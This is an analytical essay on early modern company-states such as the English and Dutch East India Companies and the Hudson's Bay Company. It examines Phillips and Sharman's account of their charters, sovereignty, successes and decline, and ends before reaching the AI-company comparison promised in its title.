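# Company-States: Phillips and Sharman's Outsourcing Empire and the Comparison with AI Companies

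## What company-states were and why rulers created them

A company-state was a trading company that private investors owned and ran for profit. It could also wage war, sign treaties, collect taxes and try criminals, which are powers now reserved to states. The two best known are the English East India Company (EIC), which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, and the Dutch East India Company (VOC, from its Dutch initials), founded in 1602. The Dutch West India Company (WIC, 1621) operated in the Atlantic, and the Hudson's Bay Company (HBC, 1670) traded furs in what is now Canada. All four had lost their governing powers by 1870. Writers have recently compared AI companies to them.

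The historian Philip Stern popularized the term "company-state" in a 2008 article and a 2011 book, *The Company-State*, both about the EIC. Older histories divided the company's history into a trading phase followed by an imperial one. Stern argued that it had been a political body as well as a commercial one since the seventeenth century. The international relations scholars Andrew Phillips, of the University of Queensland, and J.C. Sharman, of Cambridge, applied his idea to companies across three continents.

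Phillips and Sharman (2020) argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that company-states were hybrids that took shape before Europeans clearly distinguished public from private. They credit company-states with leading European expansion in much of Asia, Africa and the Americas, a role usually given to rival kingdoms. In their account, company-states also did more than the spread of the sovereign state to join the world's separate regions into a single international system, meaning the largest set of political units that deal with one another and have no authority above them.

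The last claim is the boldest. In the textbook account, which starts with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the sovereign state won out in Europe and then spread. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020), a journal article containing the core of the argument, accepts that the state beat its competitors inside Europe but argues that companies often beat states overseas for most of two centuries. Phillips and Sharman offer this as a large part of the explanation of how the global system came about, one that their discipline had left out, but not as a complete explanation.

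### The parts of a company-state

The article defines company-states by their political and commercial features. A monarch or legislature issued a charter that gave the company a monopoly on certain trade within a stated region. A monopoly was the cheapest incentive a ruler could offer investors to risk their own money. The charter also gave the company sovereign powers to found colonies, run civil and criminal courts, mint coins, tax, keep soldiers and warships, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. The Hudson's Bay Company needed permission to make war on other Europeans. Commercially, company-states had joint-stock ownership, in which many investors hold shares in one common fund; limited liability, which meant investors could lose only what they had put in; and a board of directors.

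The VOC's charter combined these parts (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). For twenty-one years, it barred anyone else in the Dutch Republic from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Any resident could invest as much or as little as they liked. Seventeen directors ran the business, eight of them from Amsterdam. East of the Cape, the company's representatives could make agreements with princes, build forts, keep armed forces, and appoint governors and judges.

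Investors also gained a new way to recover their money early. They could sell their shares through the company's bookkeeper, which opened a secondary market for people who did not want their money locked up for years (Euronews 2025). Westfries Archief's *The world's oldest share* adds that shareholders were liable only for the face value of their shares.

The EIC took longer to reach the same form. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the two founding charters, stresses that Dutch officials pushed smaller firms to merge and gave the merged company explicit powers of war and diplomacy, while private merchants formed the EIC and received no such explicit grant. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, nevertheless finds in the 1600 charter a right to fight with the Crown's ships and a power to make laws that did not contradict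 England's. The company gained the right to raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christians in 1661, received Bombay with "Sovereignty" over the port and island in 1669, and could mint money from 1677. Phillips and Sharman date its joint-stock form only from 1657. By their own criteria, then, the EIC was not fully a company-state for its first sixty years.

At their height, company-states were enormous. In the early nineteenth century, the EIC had an army of more than 250,000 and ruled a fifth of humanity, according to Phillips and Sharman's (2020) newspaper essay, *When Companies Wielded the Power of States*. The VOC had about 50,000 employees by the mid-1600s, according to the World History Encyclopedia, and sent out nearly 5,000 voyages before its end in 1799. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas, and by the late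 eighteenth its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. Phillips and Sharman also write that the HBC held about a tenth of the world's land surface, "in what is now Canada", but that must be too high, since all of Canada covers less than 7 percent of it.

The essay also values the VOC in 1637 at $7.9 trillion in today's money, a more doubtful figure that is best left out of comparisons with modern firms. Such figures start from a market value of 78 million guilders at the peak of the Dutch tulip boom, which Voronoi, a site for data graphics, now converts to $10.2 trillion. Prices can't be converted precisely across four centuries, and the result depends almost entirely on the method. Leiden Special Collections Blog's *The world's oldest share certificates* puts the purchasing power of one 6,000-guilder share at a little over €100,000. At that rate,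 78 million guilders comes to about €1.3 billion, thousands of times less. Eltaher's personal essay *VOC* estimates $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, based on the company's weight in the world economy. Even the 78 million looks doubtful. Investors had originally put in about 6.4 million guilders, so it implies a share price some twelve times face value, whereas hart.amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market* puts the shares at five times face value at the end of the century.

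### Why rulers handed out such powers

Early modern rulers found it less strange than a modern reader might to give away such powers. Since the twelfth century European lawyers had recognised the corporation, or *universitas*, as a body with rights of its own, and towns and merchant guilds had used that status to govern themselves. Private groups had also long fought wars of conquest. Phillips and Sharman cite the medieval historian Robert Bartlett, who credits the expansion of the eleventh and twelfth centuries to consortia of knights, clergy and merchants more than to kings. The crusades had made the practice familiar. Around 1600 rulers began to use the corporation, a form designed for local government, on the far side of an ocean.

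Rulers also used company-states to pursue expansion that they were, in the words of the newspaper essay, "too poor to finance themselves but too ambitious to forgo". Early modern states had trouble governing even their own territory. They sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors and ruled the provinces through local notables. England, the first major power to set up a permanent public debt, did so only in 1694. These states could not afford fleets and garrisons in Asia, but they could all see what Spain and Portugal had gained. Silver from the Americas had propped up the finances of the Spanish Habsburgs, and much of it flowed on to China and India, which made trade with Asia even more attractive. European elites also wanted spices, silks and furs.

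Under the VOC's charter, for example, the company owed the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, 25,000 pounds for its licence, and the States General invested that sum in the company's first ten-year account. The government thus acquired a stake in the Asian trade without putting up any money of its own. It was also due a share of any Spanish or Portuguese ships that the company captured after an attack, less the company's damages.

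Spain and Portugal had also relied on private money. Phillips and Sharman quote the historian Henry Kamen, who wrote that "the crown had no cash, men or weapons" for Spain's conquests in the Americas. Adventurers armed and paid for themselves under royal licence, and the Crown tried to control them afterwards. Portugal divided Brazil into fifteen captaincies and sold them to people who promised to develop the land. But the Iberian monarchs treated these arrangements as stopgaps, and never granted a lasting corporation a monopoly together with an army, courts and diplomatic powers. The English and Dutch, by contrast, kept company rule going for centuries as an alternative to rule by the state.

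This contrast leaves what I think is a fairly important gap in the explanation. If the Spanish Crown was just as ambitious and short of cash, those two factors can explain why rulers delegated, but not why some delegated to a permanent company and others to an individual with a licence.

 

Rulers probably created company-states partly because merchants had already taken the initiative. By 1602 several Dutch cities had companies sailing to Asia, which the States General could merge. In London, merchants were asking for a charter. It also mattered how much control a ruler would leave to investors, and this did much to decide which companies prospered. "Outsourcing" fits the Dutch case best, since officials there set out to build an instrument of the state. The English Crown granted a request from a group of traders and enlarged their powers over the next eight decades.

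### Whose sovereignty was it?

In his review of *Outsourcing Empire*, Oliver Krause rejects the idea that these companies were sovereigns. He argues that in law they acted outside Europe "only as vehicles on behalf of sovereign European entities". They behaved like sovereigns from day to day because home was so far away, but this did not make them legally sovereign. He thinks reliance on secondary literature led Phillips and Sharman to overrate both the companies' sovereignty and their appetite for power. His legal argument is much stronger than his complaint about power, which is hard to reconcile with Phillips and Sharman's article, where they call profit the companies' "overriding goal".

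The VOC's charter supports his view. Its representatives were to make contracts with Asian princes "in the name of the States General". Governors, judges and officers had to swear loyalty to both the States General and the company, and the company had to report their appointments for approval. The company followed the charter in at least one treaty, reproduced by World History Commons, which the Dutch commander Jan Dirckszoon Lam signed for both the States General and the company's directors. But the government needed the company's consent to use its ships, cannon or ammunition, which would be an odd restriction if the company were merely a vehicle for the state.

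In the late seventeenth century, the EIC's directors told their men in India to obtain grants from Mughal rulers in the company's name only, "not the English Nacon in general". An English court, however, traced the company's monopoly to the king's power over trade, war and peace. The ruling came in the company's suit against Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, which it filed in 1682 and won after a trial that ran from 1683 to 1684.

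Srivastava's study offers the best evidence on how the company's leaders saw its sovereignty. She collected the records of all 16,740 meetings held between 1678 and 1795 by the directors, who met three times a week, and the shareholders, who met every quarter. She read them for how the directors themselves expressed authority, because the vocabulary had not yet settled and a search for the word "sovereignty" would have missed most of what she wanted. She found that the directors mainly talked about "rights". For 1750 to 1775 she also counted how often the company's sovereignty came up as an agenda item. The count rises sharply around peace agreements with French and Dutch rivals and again after 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It is highest in 1773, when Parliament passed an act to regulate the company.

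Srivastava finds that the English East India Company at first held its powers as a privilege delegated by the Crown, but that after it conquered Bengal in 1757, its leaders increasingly treated those powers as a right of their own. In 1767 the directors separated trading profits from Bengal's tax revenue and denied that the government had a claim on the taxes. Two years later Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament that the company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", and did not mention any charter. In 1698 the company had petitioned Parliament in defence of its "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but when it opposed a bill in the early 1770s it spoke only of rights. Srivastava argues that "war awakens sovereigns" because company officials in peace talks repeatedly had to spell out what was theirs to keep or concede, and in time they came to believe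 it.

Some of this may be advocacy, since the directors talked most about their rights when Parliament was threatening to take them away. Their petition of the 1770s still appealed to the charter, and the change in wording did not last. In 1783, facing another bill, they protested at the loss of their "rights and privileges". Even a sincere claim does not establish legal title. The Commons resolved in 1773 that the company's territory and its military and civil powers "of right belong to the State", which is more or less Krause's position, although the prime minister, Lord North, then chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

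Still, Krause's "only" is too strong for the EIC after 1765, because the Mughal emperor, not London, granted the *diwani*. Warren Hastings, the company's governor-general, made a similar argument about Benares, a territory ceded by an Indian ruler. He argued that his authority there rested on Mughal law and custom, not on any Act of Parliament. The company held power from an Asian emperor as well as an English king, so it was more than the king's vehicle. Krause's objection also assumes that sovereignty has a single owner. Jean Bodin made that claim in 1576, and Thomas Hobbes repeated it in the next century, but Srivastava describes a world that mostly worked the opposite way. Under what she calls layered sovereignty, several bodies held parts of sovereignty with no settled ranking among them. Edmund Burke, prosecuting Hastings in 1788, called the company "a subordinate sovereign power",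 which is not a contradiction if sovereignty can be shared in this way.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other companies. Srivastava chose the EIC because it began at a greater distance from its government than the VOC did, which made it the company most likely to make an independent claim. The process she describes also required a conquest on the scale of Bengal, with tax revenue worth arguing over. The HBC, which depended on indigenous suppliers for almost all its furs, had no comparable conquest. In 1691 the EIC's directors wrote enviously of the VOC's "soveraigne state in India", which is good evidence of how they saw their rival, but establishing what the VOC's own seventeen directors believed would require an equally careful reading of their minutes.

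## Why some company-states prospered and others failed

Company-states often beat others trading across oceans. Phillips and Sharman credit them with four advantages: their own armed forces, money that stayed in the business for years, better control of distant employees, and freedom to deal with local rulers on almost any terms. Each advantage helped against a different kind of rival. This argument explains the VOC's success in Asia very well, but it is much weaker at explaining why similar companies mostly failed in the Atlantic.

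### Guns and patient capital

Unarmed merchant communities had traditionally dominated long-distance trade across Europe and Asia. Bandits, pirates and local rulers could seize their goods, so they had to pay others for protection. Company-states instead kept their own soldiers and warships. Both arrangements reduced profits through what economic historians call protection costs, but Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states' own forces gave them cheaper and more reliable protection than unarmed merchants could get.

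Companies also used the same forces to attack, enforcing monopolies and driving out competitors, and the Portuguese called them "Arch-pyrates of all the seas". One of the VOC's first governors-general wrote that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained". The historian Linda Colley, in her review of *Outsourcing Empire* for the London Review of Books, recounts that the VOC exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, where nutmeg grew. At Ambon, in the same region, its men waterboarded and then beheaded agents of the EIC.

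It is therefore doubtful that cheap protection was the main benefit of having an army. In *Companies in the Early Modern World*, a review of recent histories, Odegard (2022) revives the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie's argument that the VOC owed its success to seizing ports and spice-growing areas by force. On that view, the VOC prospered more by taking trade from unarmed merchants than by protecting its own trade more efficiently than they did. Unarmed merchants would have lost out under either explanation, so their defeat is not evidence for one over the other.

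Merchants outside the companies usually pooled their money for a single voyage. If the ship sank or the price of pepper collapsed, the venture could end, and creditors could claim everything the partners owned. A company-state was a legal person separate from its shareholders, and its capital stayed in the company. This patient capital let it absorb the loss of a fleet and try again. It could also withstand swings in spice prices and, increasingly, manipulate those prices.

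Shipping figures from the 1620s give this some support. Portugal sent 66 ships to Asia in that decade, while the VOC and EIC together sent 199. The historian Ron Harris takes the gap as evidence that corporations were more efficient than state-run trade, but Odegard points out that the VOC accounts for nearly all of it. The EIC sent fewer ships than Portugal, which had a third of England's population and was fighting the Dutch in Asia, the Atlantic and European waters. The VOC's lead also looks bigger than it was, because only 75 of its 145 ships came home, while the rest stayed to trade between Asian ports.

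Odegard thinks the VOC pulled ahead of the EIC because it reinvested its profits. Its shareholders could not withdraw their money and received very poor dividends in the early years, while the directors built up ships, forts and trading posts in Asia. Members of the EIC could still choose which voyages to invest in. Odegard's account fits Phillips and Sharman's argument better than it might seem, since the EIC still had no permanent joint stock and the company with permanent capital did far better. But the VOC was also much more violent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of permanent capital.

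### The VOC against the Estado da India

The Portuguese crown ran its forts and trade in Asia through the Estado da India, headquartered in Goa. The Estado had its own soldiers and did not dissolve after each voyage, so it is a better test of the company form than unarmed merchants or temporary partnerships. Phillips and Sharman argue that it lost to the VOC because it handled the principal-agent problem badly, meaning the difficulty of making people act in your interest when you cannot watch them. The problem was severe when a letter to Asia took many months to arrive.

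Portuguese officials in the East served three-year terms and had no personal stake in the crown's revenue, so many diverted as much of it as possible to themselves. The historian George Winius, whom Phillips and Sharman quote, observed that "nearly everybody was making money out of India" except the king. But the king paid for defence. His forces in Asia ran short of money, and in the seventeenth century the VOC took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands and regularly blockaded Goa.

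Better officials would not have cured everything, because the king himself wanted things other than profit. He saw the spice trade partly as a way to pay for war against Islam, and put the interests of private merchants a long way behind his own. He also liked very big ships. Rei (2024), in *Turning points in leadership*, compares Portuguese and Dutch shipping on the route around the Cape of Good Hope and argues that Portuguese kings valued giant, richly decorated vessels for the impression they made on distant rulers. By the late sixteenth century, Portuguese ships on the route averaged about 1,000 tons and some reached 2,000. In the seventeenth century, 86 percent of the ships that the VOC built were under 800 tons. Portugal lost a far higher share of its voyages:

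| Ships on the Cape route | Voyages ending in loss | Excluding enemy action |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1497–1550 | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| Portugal, 1551–1600 | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Portugal, 1601–1650 | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Portugal, 1651–1700 | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| VOC, 1602–1699 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| VOC, 1700–1794 | 4.1% | 3.4% |

Portuguese officials knew about the problem. A law of 1570 limited ships on the route to between 300 and 450 tons, but a new king relaxed it in the 1580s. In the 1620s a group of merchants and sea captains complained that the large ships were slow, overloaded and hard to steer, and persuaded the crown to restore the limit. Cargo ships then got smaller, but war galleons, which often carried cargo too, grew to as much as 1,200 tons.

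Rei sets out the logic in a short formula. Suppose a trader earns π₀ with its present ships and could earn π₁ with better ones, which cost z. It buys them if φ(π₁ − π₀) > z, where φ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the owner's decisions follow the market. If better ships would add 10 to profits and cost 6, an owner with a φ of 1 buys them. An owner with a φ of 0.5 counts the gain as only 5 and keeps the old ones. Rei assumes that kings had a lower φ than merchants, so the formula illustrates her argument but doesn't test it. The formula also allows for a rival explanation, because a newcomer with no profits to lose gains more from new technology than an established trader does. Portugal might therefore have been slower than the Dutch to change its ships even if merchants had been in charge.

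Rei does not claim to have proved that big ships caused the losses. She could find the size or type of only 18 of the 237 lost Portuguese ships. Sixteen of those were large or very large, but survivors of big wrecks were more likely to publish their stories. Still, the VOC's much fuller records for the seventeenth century also show higher losses among larger ships, which makes her explanation fairly convincing.

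The Portuguese crown did try to reward its officials for good work. *Incentives in Merchant Empires*, which compares pay from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, finds that the king's overseas workers got a larger share of their pay as bonuses than the VOC's did. The study links this to differences in how well the two organisations could monitor people, so the crown may have relied on bonuses because it could not watch its men closely. Portugal's decline also had causes other than the Dutch. Van Veen (2000), in *Decay or defeat*, traces it to developments inside and outside the empire, in Brazil, Africa and Europe as well as Asia. The contrast with the VOC is therefore good evidence that organisation mattered, but much weaker evidence of how much it mattered.

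### Keeping distant employees loyal

Directors in London and Amsterdam faced the same distances as the king in Lisbon. The Hudson's Bay Company's managers admitted in one letter to their men in North America that, "being soe farr absent", they had to leave the trade to the men's discretion. But the companies had better ways than the king of making that discretion profitable.

The EIC let its employees buy shares and trade on their own account. An employee who did both had good reason to keep the company's ports open and its local partners friendly. Even employees who broke the rules could be useful. Odegard cites the sociologist Emily Erikson's finding that they added connections between ports to the company's trading network.

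The HBC relied more on supervision. It used employment contracts, bonuses, promotions and commendations, and it kept systematic accounts. It also searched its supply ships thoroughly and intercepted private letters, presumably to catch people trading furs on the side. The EIC tolerated private trade while the HBC searched for it, which suggests that company-states had no single solution. Both companies had owners who cared about profit and managers who could keep adjusting the rules until the company was profitable.

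Phillips and Sharman accept that none of this abolished corruption. Inside the VOC, family networks ran what amounted to their own merchant firms, and much of their trade was illegal. Phillips and Sharman claim only that companies did better than kings. Some of that success also depended on the monopoly the ruler granted, rather than on clever management. In *(Un)principled Agents*, Ruderman and van Waijenburg study 292 letters of instruction from the Royal African Company, an English slave-trading company that Charles II established in 1672. They find that after the company lost its monopoly in 1698, an influx of private traders worsened its principal-agent problems on the West African coast.

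### Subject, partner or overlord

Companies also had an advantage over royal envoys, because an ambassador who grovelled before a foreign ruler humiliated his king, while a merchant could grovel with little consequence. This mattered in India, where the Mughal emperor ruled more than 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalrymen, while the EIC rarely had more than a thousand troops before 1750. From 1615 the company was formally subordinate to the emperor, and local rulers generally refused to let it build forts. One of its agents described its aim as doing business "with a great deal of submission and not much charge".

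Elsewhere the same company could act as an ally, or as the overlord of a weaker ruler. Because companies lasted for generations, they could also learn local customs and build long-term ties with brokers, interpreters and patrons, advantages that newly arrived Europeans lacked.

This argument is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the others. Phillips and Sharman's article does not compare a company's envoy with a king's envoy at the same court. Companies also could not always keep kings out of their diplomacy. The English Crown appointed ambassadors to Asia, and Odegard notes that this forced the EIC's leaders to reconsider their relationship with the Crown.

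### Kings who would not let go

Kings elsewhere saw what the Dutch and English had gained and wanted companies of their own. They liked the idea of investors paying for an empire but were unwilling to let them run it, which made investors wary.

The Danish king's East India company, founded in 1616, had too little capital, lacked the treaty-making powers of the VOC and EIC, and soon depended almost completely on him. The Portuguese crown threatened Jewish converts to Christianity with the Inquisition if they did not invest in its Brazil Company of 1649. The converts had no control over the company and received only one dividend before the king absorbed it into a government board in 1663.

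French kings made investors the most generous promises. They offered investors in several companies a guaranteed monopoly, control of management, security for their capital, limited liability and the right to sell their shares freely, and then broke every promise. Royal officials kept tight control of the first French East India Company, which Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert created in 1664. French shares were so unattractive that nobles could buy them in place of paying fines.

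However, a king strong enough to grant these rights was also strong enough to take them back. Rei (2011), in *The organization of Eastern merchant empires*, uses the relative resources of king and merchants to explain why some kings kept control of the trade from the start and others did not. Portugal chose a crown monopoly; England, the Netherlands and Sweden left the trade to private merchants; and in Denmark and France king and merchants shared control. This partly fills the gap in the account of ambitious but poor rulers, because it considers the merchants' wealth as well as the king's poverty.

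However, Phillips and Sharman are too quick to dismiss the French company as a state-directed enterprise with little commercial success. By their own account, rivalry with the French did a lot to transform the VOC and EIC and eventually to bring them down. The French turned to large armies and territorial conquest first, and the British copied them. This mostly doesn't affect the explanation of why investors avoided royal companies, since a company can lose its shareholders' money while serving its king well. It does more to weaken the claim that company-states were better instruments of expansion than state-run ventures, since changing how all its rivals operated could count as a success for the French company.

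### Asia and the Atlantic

The WIC is the hardest case for the theory. In the seventeenth century it had more capital than any other chartered company, and it came from the same country as the VOC. It plundered Portuguese shipping, drove the Portuguese from the Gold Coast in West Africa and held half of Brazil from 1630 to 1653. But the war for Brazil, where some 200,000 Portuguese had already settled, cost more than all the company's profits. Its powerful Amsterdam directors and shareholders eventually decided that peace would be more profitable.

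Phillips and Sharman attribute the failure of the Atlantic companies to geography. Much of the Atlantic world was only six weeks' sail from Europe, so European governments could easily drag companies into their wars, and rivals could easily reach the same coasts. In Asia, distance shielded companies from the worst of this and made it hard for governments at home to interfere, though it also made employees hard to control.

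The Royal African Company also struggled in the Atlantic, partly because of European wars. It depended on West African rulers for protection and for the captives it bought. Of every ten men it sent to Africa, six died in their first year and only one came home. In 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey, which had a standing army with gunpowder weapons, easily expelled the company from its fort at Whydah.

The HBC prospered by keeping a low profile. It had only sixty agents in the 1670s, and ice closed Hudson Bay for much of the year. It never asked for government help, refused to publish the names of its directors and kept white settlers to a minimum. It depended on Cree and other indigenous suppliers, which also gave it little reason for conquest.

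Odegard asks whether the VOC and EIC succeeded because of their organisation or because that organisation happened to suit conditions in Asia. Probably both mattered. The Estado da India and the Danish company did badly in Asia, so Asian conditions were not enough. The WIC was organised much like the VOC but failed in the Atlantic, so organisation was not enough either. The HBC's experience suggests that the deciding factor was isolation from European wars, which companies usually had in Asia but not in the Atlantic. But five or six companies are thin evidence for this explanation. Odegard also doubts that the WIC had enough political independence to count as a company-state. Excluding it would make the theory look better, but only by removing the failure that the theory has most trouble explaining.

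### Weak companies and the people they ruled

Colley finds an "insufficiently addressed tension" between the importance that Phillips and Sharman claim for company-states and their evidence of "just how puny and ephemeral" many were. She has a point. China and Japan largely kept company-states out until the nineteenth century, apart from a small, profitable VOC outpost off Nagasaki. Spanish soldiers killed some members of the Company of Scotland when it tried to settle in Panama. Phillips and Sharman themselves call their book "a comparative study of the failure of company-states".

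The companies' weakness is less of a problem for Phillips and Sharman's explanation of success than for their claims about the companies' importance. A company that could not defeat the Mughals had good reason to learn to flatter them, and small trading posts can still connect distant regions. Some companies were also important to state finances. The historian Michael Wagner, whose work Odegard reviews, calculates that five English chartered companies together generated at least a third of British customs revenue between 1688 and 1763, although two of them, the Levant and Russia companies, ruled no territory. The short lives of so many companies are a more serious problem for the explanation of success. If most attempts failed, the VOC and EIC look more like exceptions that survived than typical products of a superior design.

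The book also includes little about the people whom the companies ruled, beyond passing references to disasters such as the Bengal famine of 1770. This omission matters for the book's explanation as well as morally. Phillips and Sharman say that company-states managed protection costs well, but those are only the costs to the company. Violence that made the spice trade safer for the VOC was ruinous for the people of Banda. Their article does acknowledge that company violence was sometimes genocidal. If Ogilvie is right that seizing the places where spices grew made the VOC rich, then what happened to the Bandanese is part of the explanation of its success, and calling the company "efficient" leaves out most of the harm involved.

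## Why company-states disappeared and whether they could return

In the 1750s company-states were near the height of their power. By 1800 both Dutch companies had collapsed, and by 1870 the EIC and HBC had stopped governing. *Outsourcing Empire* attributes their disappearance to "intensifying geopolitical competition, ideological delegitimation, and functional redundancy" (quoted in Krause). In other words, wars became too expensive for companies, people stopped accepting that merchants should govern, and European states learned to rule distant territory themselves. The expense of war and conquest explains the most. The other two mainly explain why governments eventually replaced the companies instead of propping them up.

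### How conquest ate the profits

For about 150 years, company-states did best where distance kept them out of European wars and where local rulers were either weak enough to dominate or strong enough to protect them. Both conditions broke down in the mid-eighteenth century. Britain and France fought the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) in India and North America as well as in Europe. The Mughal empire, which had sheltered the EIC, was collapsing, and the states that replaced it fought the company and one another. New military methods also spread quickly beyond Europe, which made these opponents expensive to beat.

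Companies responded by raising bigger armies, and they needed taxes to pay for them. The EIC came to draw most of its income from Indian land taxes instead of trade. But to tax land, the company had to conquer it, defend it and pay people to govern it, and each new province brought new borders and new enemies. Phillips and Sharman describe this as "self-reinforcing militarism" and argue that the costs of governing eventually exceeded the revenue from conquest.

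The companies then needed help from governments, which wanted control in return. In 1772, seven years after it won the right to tax Bengal, the EIC could not pay its debts and asked for a loan. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the act that began regular supervision of the company. According to a review of the book in the history journal Connections, such interference would have been unthinkable a century earlier. The EIC then fought more wars in southern and western India, against Mysore and the Marathas. Wagner, whom Phillips and Sharman quote, calls the expense "disastrous for the EIC" and says it led the government to end the company's commercial independence.

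The East India Company was run for profit but kept conquering territory at a loss, probably in part because of the principal-agent problem. Its officers and officials in India could get rich from a war while shareholders in London paid for it. Robert Clive, for example, came home from Bengal with an enormous fortune.

### The VOC goes bankrupt

The VOC was in trouble long before the EIC was. Colley, in the London Review of Books, writes that it was visibly declining by the 1720s, and Phillips and Sharman say that the growing cost of governing its territories exceeded its trading revenue for most of the eighteenth century. By 1800 it was bankrupt. After the Napoleonic Wars the Dutch government built a new colonial empire on the company's territories and ran it directly from the Netherlands. The WIC needed fresh capital in 1674 and then relied on the Atlantic slave trade. It closed in 1792,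 and its territories also went to the Dutch state.

These dates fit the theory poorly. If governing was already costing the VOC more than it earned from trade for most of the century, then the worldwide wars that began in the 1750s can at most have sped up its decline. The Dutch state's new administrative abilities cannot have caused the company's collapse either. Phillips and Sharman themselves cite the historian Peer Vries, who calls the modern state, with its direct rule and its monopolies of force and taxation, a creation of the nineteenth century. The Dutch government took over because the company had run out of money. The state's later abilities better explain why it never gave the colonies to another company.

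### The EIC loses its trade and then India

In 1770 a famine struck Bengal, where the EIC had been collecting taxes for five years. Warren Hastings, who became governor there in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Phillips and Sharman count the famine among the scandals that led Britain to gradually nationalize the company.

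Edmund Burke began his attacks on the company in the same decade. Colley, drawing on the historian P.J. Marshall, explains that Burke thought an empire could be governed decently but that the company was failing India badly. He called the company "a state in disguise of a merchant". He also blamed Parliament for selling powers that were not its to sell, arguing that it "had not a right to make a market of our duties". Heather Penatzer of Princeton quotes this line in her Compact essay *Neoliberalism Comes for the Warfare State*.

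Penatzer thinks the word "outsourcing" hides how much the companies influenced the state. She writes that members of Parliament held nearly a quarter of the EIC's shares in the 1770s, and that the company steered British policy towards its shareholders' interests. That figure looks high, but even a much smaller holding would have given many legislators a stake in the company they were supposed to supervise, which may help explain why reform took so long.

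Parliament ended the EIC's trading privileges before removing it from power in India. An act of 1813 opened Indian trade to other British merchants, and an act of 1833 ended the company's remaining monopoly, on trade with China. After that the EIC was a trading company in name only. It governed India under government supervision, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. In 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army rebelled, and the following year the Crown took over the government of India. Robins (2012), in a history of the company, says it existed for 275 years, so it remained a legal body with almost nothing to do for more than a decade after losing India.

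### The HBC sells its government

The HBC lost its governing powers because it could not control or settle its territory while other people increasingly wanted the land. It didn't go bankrupt, and it had no territory like Bengal to conquer and no large army to pay for.

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company* describes how weak the company's control over its territory had become. In 1849 a court convicted Pierre-Guillaume Sayer of illegally trading furs there. Sayer belonged to the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, and the court did not sentence him because it feared a Métis riot. Small traders then competed openly with the company across the south of its territory. In the 1850s Canadians who wanted to settle the prairies accused the company of spreading the belief that the land was barren to protect its furs.

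By the 1860s only about 13,000 white settlers lived in the company's territories, according to Colley, and politicians in London and Canada also feared that Americans would move in after their civil war. Phillips and Sharman stress this fear, but the company's owners had changed as well. In 1863 the International Financial Society bought a controlling interest, and most of the new shareholders cared less about furs than about land speculation. The new owners were willing to sell the territory to a government that wanted it.

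Under terms of March 1869, printed in The Gazette, Britain's official newspaper, the Hudson's Bay Company was to surrender "all the rights of government" to the Crown. Canada paid the company £300,000, although Phillips and Sharman write that the British imperial government bought out these rights. The company also received a twentieth of the fertile land to be opened for settlement, and kept the land around its trading posts. According to the Manitoba Museum, the company signed the deed in November 1869, but unrest at the Red River settlement delayed the transfer until 15 July 1870.

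The Hudson's Bay Company profited from this land and later became a department store chain. Phillips and Sharman's book and several reviews therefore describe it as a survivor, but that is no longer true. The retailer filed for creditor protection in March 2025, and Global News (2025) reported that its final sales would end on 1 June, with more than 8,300 workers losing their jobs. Canadian Tire, another retailer, bought the name and brand for $30 million.

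The Hudson's Bay Company's 1670 charter has outlasted its stores and passed into public hands in June 2026, according to Bickis's *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum* (2026). At the ceremony, Ovide Mercredi, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, said that the king had granted the territory "as if our lands and territories were empty". In November, the four institutions that share the charter asked the public how to handle access to it and teaching about it, according to CP24's *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (2026).

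### Legitimacy and redundancy

Phillips and Sharman argue that British thinkers increasingly separated political power from the market. Under mercantilism, the older approach to trade, governments used monopolies and restrictions to gain wealth at their rivals' expense. Adam Smith and other political economists attacked monopolies and favoured voluntary exchange. Critics who accepted this view wanted to open the EIC's trade to competition and give its governing powers to the state.

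The review in *Connections* objects that this history is too simple. Recent historians have rejected the idea of a neat transition from mercantilism to liberalism, partly because French theorists did so much to found political economy. Ideas and commercial practices passed between rival empires more haphazardly than the book allows.

The HBC's history strengthens the objection. In 1821, eight years after opening Indian trade to competition, Parliament extended the HBC's monopoly to more of North America. It renewed the grant in 1838, five years after ending the EIC's last monopoly, and in 1849 Britain gave the HBC a new colony to run, Vancouver Island. If Parliament opposed company rule on principle, it did so very selectively. Loss of legitimacy probably did the most harm to companies that were already expensive or scandalous.

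The book also gives a legal reason for the decline, which an Independent Institute review treats as one of the most prominent. Company-states had made separate bargains with local rulers and respected local customs. In the nineteenth century, Europeans built a system of international law around states that left little room for such arrangements. European governments also turned against private violence, and in 1856 several agreed to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade.

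It is easier to see how states made the companies redundant. Governments began to choose salaried colonial officials by competitive examination instead of selling posts or giving them to friends, so they could better trust officials they could not watch. They also suppressed piracy, so ordinary merchants could cross oceans without their own warships. Patient capital was the only distinctive advantage of company-states that kept its full value, and a joint-stock company could have it without governing anyone.

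### The revival that failed

European governments tried company rule again in the late nineteenth century, so it cannot have become completely unacceptable. Phillips and Sharman accept this in their article, writing that the changes had made company-states unworkable but not "normatively unthinkable".

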